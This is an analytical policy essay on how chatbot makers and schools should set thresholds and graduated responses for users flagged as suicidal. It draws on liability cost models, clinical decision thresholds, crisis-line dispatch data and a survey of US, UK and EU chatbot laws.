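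A chatbot company can argue that it is more like the church than the psychiatrist, because it has never met the user and most of its flags may be wrong. The families can reply that no pastor talks to millions of distressed people or has software that scores every sentence. Both arguments have some merit, but a duty to alert relatives or police about every suicidal user would require more of OpenAI than *Bellah* requires of a psychiatrist. A duty to respond with reasonable care would fit these cases better, and could require a company to review the most serious flags promptly and offer those users a human counsellor.

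### Why a company's best threshold may be too low

Liability affects a company's threshold because a missed case and a false alarm cost the company very different amounts. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged person is in real danger, M the cost of leaving such a person alone and F the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which gives:

threshold = F ÷ (F + M)

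We start with the costs to users when the response is a police visit. Suppose a visit would prevent a death in one out of ten true cases, and we value a life at $10 million. Leaving a true case alone then costs $1 million on average. If a mistaken visit costs the person $20,000 in fear, hospital bills and lost work, the best threshold for users is $20,000 ÷ $1,020,000, or about a 2% chance that the case is true.

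For the company, if one missed case in 100 leads to a $5 million settlement, each missed case costs $50,000 on average, while a false alarm costs perhaps $100 in staff time. Its best threshold is therefore $100 ÷ $50,100, or 0.2%. This is ten times lower because the company undervalues false alarms far more than missed cases, though it undervalues both.

Suppose the software flags 10,000 people. Of these, 100 each have a 20% chance of being in real danger, 900 have a 3% chance and the other 9,000 have a 0.5% chance.

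| Policy | False alarms | Missed cases | Cost to users | Cost to company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit nobody | 0 | 92 | $92 million | $4.6 million |
| Visit those above 2% | 953 | 45 | $64 million | $2.3 million |
| Visit everyone flagged | 9,908 | 0 | $198 million | $1.0 million |

Visiting everyone saves the company about $1.3 million compared with using a 2% threshold, but leaves users $134 million worse off. Users would be better off even if the company visited no one.

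The $100 figure is based on the assumption that people who get a mistaken visit rarely sue. They may never learn that the company made the call, and the police or hospital did most of the harm. The Stored Communications Act permits emergency disclosures and protects companies from suits over disclosures it authorises. Legal costs are another obstacle. Edelson PC (2026), which represents the Raines, charges clients nothing unless they win. If such a firm keeps a third of what it recovers, it earns about $1.7 million from a $5 million settlement but less than $7,000 from $20,000 in damages, which won't pay for a lawsuit against OpenAI.

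If a rule required the company in this example to pay $900 to each person it wrongly sent police to, its cost per false alarm would rise to $1,000 and its threshold to 2%. Deciding who was wrongly visited would be difficult because some people deny suicidal thoughts to avoid being hospitalized.

A company also loses money if false alarms drive users away. If each false alarm cost it $2,000 in lost business and bad publicity, its best threshold would be 3.8%, higher than the 2% that is best for users. So the law does not always push companies towards too many visits. It is most likely to do so where users can't leave, as in schools.

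### When a flag becomes evidence

A company can also reduce its legal risk by not monitoring what users write. In 1991 a court found CompuServe not liable for defamatory material that it hadn't reviewed in one of its forums. Four years later another court allowed a similar claim against Prodigy, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 partly so that companies wouldn't risk greater liability by moderating. If Section 230 doesn't cover chatbots, monitoring conversations could increase their makers' liability in the same way.

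A flag can become evidence in court, as the lawsuits over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, show. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI's software had flagged the alleged shooter's account eight months before the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that reviewers judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that the company's public relations leadership overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. It closed the account. It has said that it considered alerting the police but didn't (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman later apologised.

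If OpenAI had never scanned the account, the plaintiffs would not have their best evidence that the company knew. The Raines likewise cite the 377 messages that they say OpenAI's software flagged.

A second invented example shows how this can reward a company for doing less. Suppose 100 users would die by suicide in a year if the company did nothing, and software could flag 60 of them. Showing those 60 a helpline card would prevent three deaths, while having staff review their cases and arrange help would prevent 15. Each successful lawsuit would cost the company $5 million.

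If courts ask only what the company knew, suppose a family's chance of winning is:

- 1 in 1,000 if the company never flagged the person
- 1 in 500 if it flagged them and showed a card, because it can say that it directed them to help
- 1 in 200 if a reviewer read the case and the help failed, because the family can argue that the company knew of the danger and did too little

Suppose courts also ask what the company should have known. The chance rises to 1 in 50 if the company never scanned, or if it flagged someone and showed only a card. It stays at 1 in 200 after a proper review, and at 1 in 1,000 for people whom reasonable software missed.

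| Policy | Deaths | Legal cost if only actual knowledge counts | Legal cost if the company should have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scanning | 100 | $0.5 million | $10 million |
| Scanning and a helpline card | 97 | $0.8 million | $5.9 million |
| Scanning, review and help | 85 | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |

The safest policy for users costs the company the most under the first rule, even before it pays its reviewers, and the least under the second. But the second rule also makes missed cases more expensive, which pushes companies towards more police visits. Courts could limit this by judging whether the company took reasonable care, and by treating a needless police visit as a failure of care too.

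### How companies have behaved

There is some evidence that helpline messages help protect companies from liability. OpenAI's first public defence in the Raine case relied on the number of times ChatGPT had directed Raine to help. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over false statements about a man, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings and the company's efforts to reduce errors, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. That ruling doesn't show that a helpline number would satisfy a jury after a death, but a company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to show the number often and keep a record of each time.

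The evidence that companies avoid knowledge is weaker. In early 2025 OpenAI wasn't searching chats for signs of self-harm, and Facebook didn't track what happened after its calls to the police. Each choice left the company with fewer potentially embarrassing records, but there are also innocent explanations, such as protecting privacy. OpenAI has since added reviewers, alerts and notes about earlier conversations, all of which create more evidence that families could use against it.

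OpenAI doesn't seem to escalate self-harm cases to protect itself from lawsuits either, since it hasn't listed calling the police among its responses for adults. It may worry more about losing users' trust than about being sued.

Defensive escalation is more likely in schools. RAND's researchers found that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to police when no staff are available, and the counsellor in the Connecticut case felt she had no choice but to call them. However, she spoke of guilt rather than of being sued, and a school with nobody on duty at weekends may not know what else to do. A better test would compare how often schools call the police before and after a state changes their legal liability.

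### Whether lawsuits made chatbots safer

Supporters of liability can point to the timing of new safeguards. Character.AI introduced parental controls in March 2025, five months after Garcia sued. The Raines sued OpenAI that August, and a week later the company announced a 120-day plan that included alerts to parents. By May 2026 it had launched Trusted Contact. NPR reported in August 2026 that most AI companies had tightened their safeguards over the past year.

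Lawsuits can also produce results faster than legislation. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former partner would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days, a judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs and ruled that his account should stay blocked, Bloomberg Law reported. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) notes that court rulings could force companies to tighten safeguards even without new laws.

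The timing alone does not establish that the lawsuit prompted the changes. According to Axios, OpenAI said its work on recognising distress was already under way when the Raines sued. That is plausible, since a company is unlikely to design a system of linked family accounts in a week. Misaligned Mag's *Into the Chatbot Abyss* (2025) argues instead that announcing such changes weeks after GPT-5's launch shows how little they had mattered in testing. Both accounts could be partly right, because a lawsuit can speed up a slow project.

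The deaths behind the lawsuits also led to news stories, public anger and a Senate hearing, any of which could have prompted the same changes. There are also now so many suits that almost any safeguard will come soon after one. Bond counted more than 30 against AI companies before September 2026, most of them over ChatGPT. If 20 suits against OpenAI had arrived evenly over a year, any new feature would have come within about 18 days of the last suit. Suits actually arrive in batches, which leaves longer gaps, but the fact that a safeguard followed a suit is still weak evidence by itself that the suit prompted it.

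Comparing companies that families have sued with companies they haven't wouldn't settle the question either, because a company may improve its product when it sees a competitor sued. Internal documents would be better evidence. If they showed that engineers had asked for parental alerts in 2024 and that managers approved them two days after the Raines sued, it would be hard to deny that the suit had an effect. Courts can order companies to hand over such documents, but if a case settles first, the public may never see them.

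## Specifying an objective that serves the person flagged

Lawsuits may push a company to do more for users at risk, but someone still has to decide what its system should achieve. The objective is whatever the designers try to improve when they choose software, set thresholds and judge staff. Companies tend to publish measures that are easy to count, such as accuracy, the number of alerts and the speed of escalation, but a system can improve on all three while its users fare worse.

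### What the usual measures reward

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. If 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicide risk in a week, software that never flags anyone is correct for 99.85% of users. The software in the ChatGPT example flags 90% of the users with such signs and 1% of the rest, so it is correct for only 99.0%. A team that chose between the two on accuracy alone would therefore choose the software that never flags anyone.

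A company can raise its number of alerts by lowering the threshold, but nearly all the extra alerts will be false. The number can also fall for good reasons. If a school hires a counsellor whom students trust, fewer of them may write about suicide, and a manager who looks only at the number of alerts will think the software has got worse.

Speed matters a great deal during a suicide attempt, but a reviewer who is judged on how quickly they escalate cases has a reason to skip the surrounding messages and the second phone call. In the Connecticut case, three police officers arrived 15 minutes after one unanswered call to ask about an old poem, a visit that would count as a success if judged only by response time.

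### A threshold for each response

A better objective starts with what a response does to the person who gets it. The formula from the company's cost model can serve this purpose if its two costs give way to B, the benefit of the response to a true case, and H, its harm to someone who isn't one. Acting is then worthwhile when the chance of a true case is above the threshold p*:

p* = H ÷ (B + H)

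*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) traces the formula to work that Pauker and Kassirer published almost 50 years earlier to help doctors decide when to treat.

In this worked example, a true case is someone who will attempt suicide within a week if nobody helps. About one attempt in 60 is fatal. If a life is valued at $10 million and something is added for injury and suffering, the harm to the person from an attempt comes to about $200,000. The other inputs in the example are guesses.

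| Response | Attempts prevented | Benefit to a true case (B) | Harm of a false alarm (H) | Threshold (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline card | 1% | $2,000 | $1 | 0.05% |
| Message to a trusted contact | 10% | $20,000 | $200 | 1% |
| Police visit | 30% | $60,000 | $20,000 | 25% |

For the police visit, the threshold is $20,000 ÷ $80,000, or 25%. In the liability example, the threshold for the same response was 2%, because the true cases were far deadlier and a visit saved a life one time in ten. A company therefore can't reuse a threshold after changing the target.

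The platform also cannot use one threshold for every response. If the threshold were a 1% chance of attempting suicide, each police visit to a person just above it would do $19,200 more harm than good on average. If it were 25%, someone with a 10% chance would get neither a card nor a message, though the message would be worth $1,820 to them on average.

A response that passes its threshold is better than doing nothing, but another response may be better still. At a 30% chance, the police visit gains $4,000 on average, while the message to a trusted contact gains $5,860. Putting the visit's extra harm and extra benefit, compared with the message, into the same formula gives $19,800 ÷ ($40,000 + $19,800), so the visit becomes the better choice above 33%.

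Research on patients also supports separate thresholds. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues modelled two responses to a high risk score. Follow-up phone calls cost $96 a patient and cut suicide attempts by 17%, while cognitive behavioural therapy cost $1,088 and cut them by 53%. For the calls to be good value, at least 0.8% of the flagged patients had to be people who would attempt suicide, compared with at least 1.7% for the therapy.

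These thresholds are low partly because the model counts the cost of a wrongly flagged patient's appointment and time, but not their distress. Leaving out distress is a reasonable simplification for an offer of therapy, which a patient can refuse, but it wouldn't be for a police visit. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) similarly argue in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* that a low positive predictive value may not matter if being flagged does no harm and the response has other benefits, so the same model can be worth using for one response and not for another.

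Some people will object to putting a value on a frightening night or a broken friendship. Nixon and colleagues avoid this problem by rearranging the formula. A reviewer starts with p, the chance that the person is a true case, and calculates (1 − p) ÷ p. The result is how many times worse leaving a true case alone would have to be than acting on a false alarm for acting to be justified. At a 5% chance, the answer is 19, so the reviewer can ask whether failing to send police to a true case would really be 19 times as bad as sending them by mistake.

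All these calculations need a real probability, so a company would first have to check how often people with a given score go on to attempt suicide.

### Responses that harm people at risk

The table assumes that a response can only help someone who is suicidal, which is unrealistic when the response is a police visit. According to the 988 Lifeline's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention …* (2024), an involuntary intervention can leave someone ashamed or traumatised, with an ambulance bill and lost wages, and less willing to ask for help again. These harms can affect a suicidal person as easily as someone wrongly flagged.

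If the visit does $20,000 of harm to everyone who gets one, a true case gains $40,000 instead of $60,000, and the threshold rises from 25% to 33%. When the harm is the same for everyone, the formula becomes H ÷ B, where B is the benefit before subtracting the harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives an equivalent rule for medical treatments, dividing a treatment's harm by the share of bad outcomes it prevents.

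*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The drug is worth taking only for patients with at least a 10% risk of a heart attack. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

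A response can also do more harm than good to people who are correctly flagged. Suppose a visit leads to a hospital stay that makes the person more suicidal, and the total harm to a true case is $65,000, leaving that person $5,000 worse off. The visit would then be unjustified however likely the person was to be suicidal, and better detection would only mean that more of the people harmed were already suicidal.

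Researchers disagree about whether this happens often. Lundahl (2024), in *Suicide-preventive compulsory admission is not a proportionate measure*, argues that for most suicidal patients, compulsory admission can't be assumed to do more good than harm if its only purpose is to prevent suicide. The evidence includes a 15-year comparison of matched patients, in which locked wards had more suicide attempts than open ones and didn't seem to prevent more suicides. Other researchers attribute most of the link between admission and suicide to who gets admitted, and no controlled trial has settled the question.

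Lundahl accepts that compulsory treatment can greatly help people with psychosis or mania who don't realise they are ill. Together with the Allegheny County study of patients whose cases were judgement calls, this suggests that a platform shouldn't assume police intervention and hospitalisation will help someone in a borderline case, even if the software is right that they are suicidal.

### Comparing systems by net benefit

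The threshold formula helps to decide about one person. To compare whole systems, medical researchers use net benefit, which counts the true flags and subtracts the false ones at an exchange rate:

net benefit = (sensitivity × base rate) − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × w

The exchange rate *w* is the share of a true flag that one false alarm cancels out. It equals p* ÷ (1 − p*), where p* is the threshold. With a threshold of 25%, *w* is one-third, so three false alarms cancel out one true flag.

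We can apply this to 100,000 users, 17 of whom would attempt suicide within the week, using the two flagging thresholds from the ChatGPT example. At the low threshold (90% sensitivity, 99% specificity), the software flags about 15 of the 17 and about 1,000 other people. At the high threshold (60% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity), it flags about 10 of the 17 and about 100 others. Real software would probably do much worse. The table uses the values of p* from the first example.

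| Response to every flag | Net benefit, low flagging threshold | Net benefit, high flagging threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline card | 15 | 10 |
| Message to a trusted contact | 5 | 9 |
| Police visit | −318 | −23 |

Scores are in true flags per 100,000 users, and doing nothing scores zero. The low flagging threshold is better for cards and the high one is better for messages. Sending police to everyone flagged is worse than doing nothing at either threshold. Showing a card to all 100,000 users every week would score −33, because even a dollar's worth of irritation adds up across so many users.

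A few studies of suicide prediction already report net benefit. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* used it to evaluate a model for patients taking medicines such as methadone for opioid addiction. The model was better than screening everyone only at thresholds above 0.06%. *Development and temporal validation of a screening-based prediction model for suicidal ideation* reported a positive net benefit for students seeking counselling, at a threshold of about 13%. That threshold came from the Youden index, a statistic that gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity. The index doesn't account for what the counsellor does next, so it can't show whether 13% is the right threshold for that action.

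The arithmetic is easy, but most of the inputs are missing. No platform appears to have published:

- the chance that a person with a given score will attempt suicide
- the share of attempts that each response prevents among the people flagged
- the distress, cost and lost trust that a false alarm causes
- the harm that each response does to people who are at risk, including any who hide their thoughts afterwards

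Rough ranges can still settle some questions. If a mistaken police visit does between $5,000 and $50,000 of harm, the threshold in the first table lies between 8% and 45%. In the ChatGPT example, only 1.5% of flags were followed by an attempt within a week, which is too low to justify a visit even at the 8% threshold.

Researchers could narrow the ranges by asking people what they would accept. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes a way to estimate thresholds from people's intuitive weighing of harms. Good participants would include people who received a welfare check by mistake and people whose lives were saved by a welfare check.

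### What counts as the person's welfare

Suppose a woman has lived with suicidal thoughts for ten years. One night she tells a chatbot that they are worse than usual, that she has a plan, and that she doesn't want anyone called. People who agree on how likely each outcome is can still disagree about what would be good for her.

Those who put preventing death first would send help, and the 988 Lifeline gives three reasons for doing so. First, research suggests that people are usually ambivalent about dying until the very end. Second, suicidal distress can narrow a person's thinking so that they can't see other ways out, and psychosis, alcohol or drugs may impair their judgement further. Third, anyone who calls a suicide prevention service seems to be ambivalent. The third reason only partly applies to the woman, because she confided in a chatbot and didn't call a service that exists to keep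 people alive.

Many clinicians take a similar view. The Swedish psychiatrists interviewed for *Ethical deliberations about involuntary treatment* typically treated suicidal patients as a clear example of justified compulsory care. Some, however, argued that suicide risk alone isn't enough, because a decision to die might be rational. Others thought that possibility was irrelevant in everyday practice. *Should compulsory admission to hospital be part of suicide prevention strategies?* cites evidence that compulsory admission sometimes saves lives, but points out that a society that allows it must also accept detaining people who would never have died by suicide.

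Preventing death can also become a poor objective if it displaces all other aims. Sweden has a "vision zero" for suicide. *Skepticism towards the Swedish vision zero for suicide* reports interviews with 12 psychiatrists, several of whom said that colleagues already overuse compulsory care "just in case" and that the goal would make this worse.

A second view is that the woman's refusal should be decisive if she is competent to make it. Trans Lifeline, an American hotline whose operators are all transgender, comes closest to this view. Its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* explains that it contacts the authorities only if the caller asks, if there is a credible threat to someone else, or if child abuse laws require it. Its *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to all non-consensual interventions.

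Trans Lifeline also argues that a police visit can increase the risk of suicide, because it can out a young caller to their family, lead to homelessness or end in abuse by officers. Callers speak more openly when they know that nobody will send the police. In Trans Lifeline's 2015 survey of about 800 trans people, roughly 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and more than half of those said they would feel unsafe doing so.

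The survey is good evidence that fear keeps some people from calling, but it can't show how many would call a line that promised not to intervene. Trans Lifeline reports better results from its approach but gives no figures for attempts or deaths. A few callers may have died whom an ambulance would have saved, and others may be alive because they had somewhere safe to call, but nobody has compared the two numbers.

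The third view is based on how much the woman will suffer over months and years. Lundahl describes evidence that taking control away from people who repeatedly harm themselves can reinforce their suicidal feelings, and that many patients benefit from learning to handle crises themselves. On this view, the best response may be to keep her talking, connect her with a counsellor if she agrees, and check on her the next day, although this approach fails if she dies that night.

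On the first view, H is so small beside the value of a life that the threshold is close to zero. The second doesn't fit the formula because it treats a competent refusal as a limit on intervention rather than a harm to be weighed. The third uses the formula but includes harms that appear long after the crisis. All three support offering the woman a counsellor. They differ on what to do if she refuses and seems likely to attempt suicide that night. A company can therefore build most of its system without settling the disagreement, but it should say publicly which view its staff will follow in that case.

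The third view seems the best general objective, as long as it gives death heavy weight. It includes both the lives that visits save and those that may be lost because people fear a visit, whereas a count of rescues includes only the lives saved.

### Graduated response in practice

A graduated response begins with the mildest step that could work and moves to a stronger one only if that fails. The fullest published version is 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), which requires counsellors to ask every caller about suicide. Counsellors try to agree a plan with any caller at imminent risk and use the least invasive step that can keep the person safe. They may send emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when the caller can't or won't act to stay safe, or when an attempt has already begun. A supervisor reviews every such decision, ideally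 within 72 hours.

*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) gives the best figures on how often crisis-line counsellors send emergency services. Drapeau is a researcher at Vibrant, the organisation that runs 988. At the centres that reported data on imminent risk between late 2019 and 2023, counsellors sent emergency services on 2.0% of nearly two million calls. Of the 66,209 calls from people at imminent risk, 25% led to a dispatch with consent and 25% to one without. In another 8%, responders couldn't find the person. That would leave about four in ten without a dispatch, but the centres recorded risk and dispatches separately, so the categories may not match exactly.

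When people called about somebody else, though, dispatches without consent outnumbered those with consent. In two sets of data from 2020 and 2021, they made up 20.5% of imminent-risk calls against 13.9%, and 28.3% against 16.0%. A platform that calls the police about a user is in much the same position as these callers. Under the 988 policy, counsellors are to try to reach the person at risk directly, and a chatbot company can do that more easily than most callers because the user is already talking to its chatbot.

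A rule to use the least intrusive response can also lead staff to do too little. Drapeau recounts that researchers who monitored calls in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services to only six callers and began no rescue in ten cases. Those findings led to the first version of the policy. The rule works only if "least intrusive" means the mildest response likely to work, which often means sending an ambulance during an attempt.

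Staff also interpret such rules differently. In 2007, one crisis centre sent emergency services in response to 0.5% of its calls and another in response to 8.5%. Differences between their callers may explain some of that gap. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, a guide for staff, now defines imminent risk as a belief that the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future unless someone acts. Drapeau warns that applying this definition still depends heavily on the counsellor's judgement. The data cover dispatches but not what happened to callers afterwards, so they show that staff can often avoid involving police, but not that callers were better off.

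*SLIP & ETHICS* (Kim, 2026) tested a graduated system in a Korean journaling app. After each diary entry, the software gave no response, showed a gentle question about how the writer was doing, or showed crisis resources. Among 36 entries from real users, it gave no response to 32, showed the gentle question after four and never showed crisis resources, so these entries did not test how the system handles a crisis.

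Kim therefore wrote 91 entries for five invented people. The software did not respond to any of the ten entries by a happily absorbed writer, and it showed crisis resources for five of the ten by someone in crisis. But it did nothing on eight consecutive days when another character was barely sleeping, spending impulsively and had stopped taking medication. Its designers had instructed it not to treat high energy as an illness, and it classified these entries as enthusiasm. When Kim added specific warning signs and used a larger model, the software responded on six of the eight days and still did not respond to the happy writer.

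Three days in a row with a gentle question should have triggered crisis resources, but a character with a history of trauma got the gentle question for 81% of 31 entries and crisis resources for only 3%. Unless the entries were spread over a long period, this safeguard can't have been working. A company needs to test each step of a graduated system as well as the software that assigns the first one.

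### Preferences, fixed limits and fairness

People differ in how much they fear each response, and the threshold can reflect this. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm by how heavily the patient weighs it. In the example where a police visit harms everyone equally, the usual threshold of 33% rises to 67% for someone who minds a visit twice as much as most people, and to 100% for someone who minds it three times as much. Few users will want to choose a multiplier, but an app could work one out from a simple question, such as whether they would rather staff tried a friend, a crisis counsellor or the police first. Supervisors at 988 already have a similar prompt on their checklist, which covers whether the counsellor tried to include the person's wishes and explored whether they had an advance directive.

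Some limits should hold whatever the score. A formula that adds up benefits can justify serious harm to one person if enough others gain a little, and it can go badly wrong if the software is overconfident. Suppose the software reports a 40% chance of an attempt and the first table's figures apply. If it is right, a police visit gains $12,000 on average. If the true chance is 4%, the visit loses $16,800. A company could guard against this with fixed rules, for example that:

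- nobody sends police until a person has read the messages and found signs of an attempt or an immediate plan
- nobody alerts a relative whom the user has described as dangerous
- no school uses a flag to punish a student

Under the first rule, someone could die if no reviewer is on duty, but that is a reason to staff the service at night rather than let the software call the police. The second rule is harder to defend in every case because a frightened teenager may exaggerate, but staff can contact another adult or a crisis team instead.

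Using the same threshold for everyone may be unfair to some groups. The 988 Lifeline warns that police encounters do disproportionate harm to people of colour, disabled people and LGBTQ people. Suppose a mistaken visit does $40,000 of harm on average in one group and $20,000 in another. The formula gives a threshold of 40% for the first group and 25% for the second. A company that used both thresholds would send help to the first group less readily in a real emergency, while one that used 25% for everybody would expose that group to more harm from mistaken visits. It is better to make visits less dangerous, for instance by asking for a clinician, which lowers the threshold for everyone.

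The same score can also mean different things in different groups. A study by Coley and colleagues, reported in Psychiatric News (2021), found that models for predicting suicide from health records may be less accurate for Black and American Indian or Alaska Native patients. People with less access to care have thinner records. Software that scans messages uses other data, but it may have been trained on fewer examples of how some groups talk about distress. If a score that means a 25% chance for most users means only a 10% chance for one group, each police visit at that score would do $12,000 more harm than good to people in that group.

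The people flagged are the best source for several of the missing numbers. Companies and schools could send everyone flagged the follow-up survey suggested for wrongly flagged students, and also ask what harm the response did them. They could then estimate H from people's experience instead of guessing it. The survey answers can't be the whole objective, because people who have died can't answer and those who felt betrayed may not want to. Someone who is furious a week after a rescue may be grateful a year later, so it makes sense to ask twice. The survey should include flagged people the company chose not to respond to, since some of them will have wanted help.

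## Testing, reporting and appeal

Any company could survey the people it flags and publish the results, but hardly anyone outside the company can require it to. The laws that American states have passed since 2025 mostly require a written procedure for users in crisis. A few also require a yearly count of referrals to crisis services.

### American laws on chatbots

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with laws on companion chatbots by June 2026, although it names only eleven. All of them require companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a service such as 988. Because these laws apply to chatbots, they don't cover Gaggle, Beacon or Facebook's scanning of posts.

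New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires a company to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and refer the user to crisis services. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The law has no section on reporting, so a company can comply without telling anyone how well its detection works.

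California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a company to publish its procedure. From July 2027, the company must also file an annual report, limited to the number of times it referred users to crisis services and a description of its procedures. A state office will post the referral figures online. According to a July 2025 analysis by a California Assembly committee, an earlier version of the bill also required regular outside audits and data on how often suicidal thoughts came up in conversations. The legislature dropped both requirements.

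A change in the number of referrals is hard to interpret without knowing how many were correct. In the ChatGPT example, raising the threshold cut the number of users flagged each week from 10.2 million to 1.7 million. If each flag led to one referral, referrals would fall by 83%, but the number of people correctly referred would fall by only about a third, from 1.2 million to 810,000. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the software is making more mistakes.

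Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in March 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and require companies to publish the number of referrals. Washington's law treats eating disorders as a form of self-harm, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, ChatGPT offered no crisis hotline in reply to any message about eating disorders, so OpenAI may have to change those replies.

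The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) also requires companies to use clinical best practice to decide what a chatbot does when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. This is useful because chatbots tend to become less reliable in long conversations. But the law covers only chatbots that, among other things, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics. In its *Comparison Chart* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, calls this definition narrower than those in California and Washington. A general-purpose chatbot may fall outside it. Each Oregon report is due by 31 December and covers the previous calendar year, so the public may not learn of a referral made in January 2027 until the end of 2028.

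California's second law, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, goes furthest. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its requirements begin on 1 July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). If a company decides that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that companies will have to alert parents, but the text in *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) allows either response.

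The duty to alert a parent doesn't apply if the alert could put the child in serious danger. This would protect someone like Amara, the invented 14-year-old with an abusive father. However, a separate rule requires the company to notify a parent "if practicable" when it learns that a child has seriously harmed themselves, and that rule doesn't repeat the exception.

Adam's Law also requires an independent audit by January 2029 and every two years after that. Auditors will look at how each company tested its safeguards, but the law doesn't require anyone to find out what happened to children after an alert. The public will get a high-level summary. The attorney general will get a more detailed one and can request the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential.

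New York passed another law in October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Among other things, it bans chatbots from encouraging self-harm when they talk to under-18s. The law sets up a public website for complaints and allows penalties of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). The penalties could also include shutting down the chatbot, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

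McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to get states to exempt some of the companies' key products from these laws.

### Britain, the European Union and the FDA

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, platforms must assess and act to reduce the risk that users will see illegal or harmful content. The regulator, Ofcom, formally asked certain services for their risk assessment records in April 2026. Ofcom's *New priority offences*, published that June, extended its existing measures on illegal content to material that encourages serious self-harm. These duties protect people from what others post, but don't require a platform to show that its response to a suicidal user helped.

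Many chatbots fall outside the Online Safety Act. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the Act covers chatbots only if they let users interact with each other, search the internet or generate pornography. Ministers can use two Acts passed in April 2026 to extend the rules, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that Ofcom isn't recommending its own changes on chatbot content for now because new legislation may deal with it.

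The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring published error rates. Online platforms must report how accurate their automated content moderation is and how often it may be wrong. The largest platforms must also assess risks to users' mental health and pay for yearly independent audits. If Instagram's software deletes a suicidal post in France, the user can appeal to Instagram and then to an independent dispute body. But this right covers decisions about content and accounts, so it gives little help to someone whose post led a platform to contact a relative. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths, to the European Commission.

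The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that a product works only if the product is a medical device, which depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would probably need the FDA's permission, while a general-purpose chatbot that happens to comfort a depressed person usually wouldn't. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices based on generative AI, the agency had not authorised any.

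A company can therefore avoid FDA regulation by making no medical claims, even if many suicidal people use its product. Adam's Law partly closes this gap by requiring companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat children, unless the FDA regulates the chatbot as a medical device.

| Rules | Procedure | Count of referrals | Evidence of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
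| New York, 2025 law | Yes | No | No |
| California, SB 243 | Yes | Yes, from July 2027 | No |
| Oregon and Washington | Yes | Yes | No |
| California, Adam's Law | Yes, with audits | No, but SB 243's count still applies | Tests of safeguards only |
| New York, 2026 law | Bans certain features | No | No |
| UK Online Safety Act | Yes, for harmful content | No | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, for content | No, but error rates for moderation | No |
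| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most powerful models | No | Serious incidents only |
| FDA | Yes, for medical devices | No | Yes, for medical devices |

### What a records request can reveal

Public-records laws make schools easier to examine than companies, but requests under them still reveal little. When Budington asked the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, for audits of Gaggle, the district sent only alert counts, a customer survey and two news stories. The stories were about a sexual predator and a threatened school shooting, so neither showed that the software prevents suicide.

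A records law only gives access to documents that already exist. It can't make a district commission an audit, and it usually doesn't cover a private company's files. Lawrence could have learned more through its contract. A district about to spend $162,000 can insist on seeing test results and the score behind each alert, and refuse to buy if the supplier won't provide them. Users of ChatGPT and Facebook don't have that bargaining power, and they can't use a public-records request to get documents from OpenAI or Meta.

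### Testing before launch

Before switching on new software, a company could have it score ordinary messages for a week without sending any alerts. Clinicians could then read a sample of messages from users who had agreed to share their chats, as users of Ash did.

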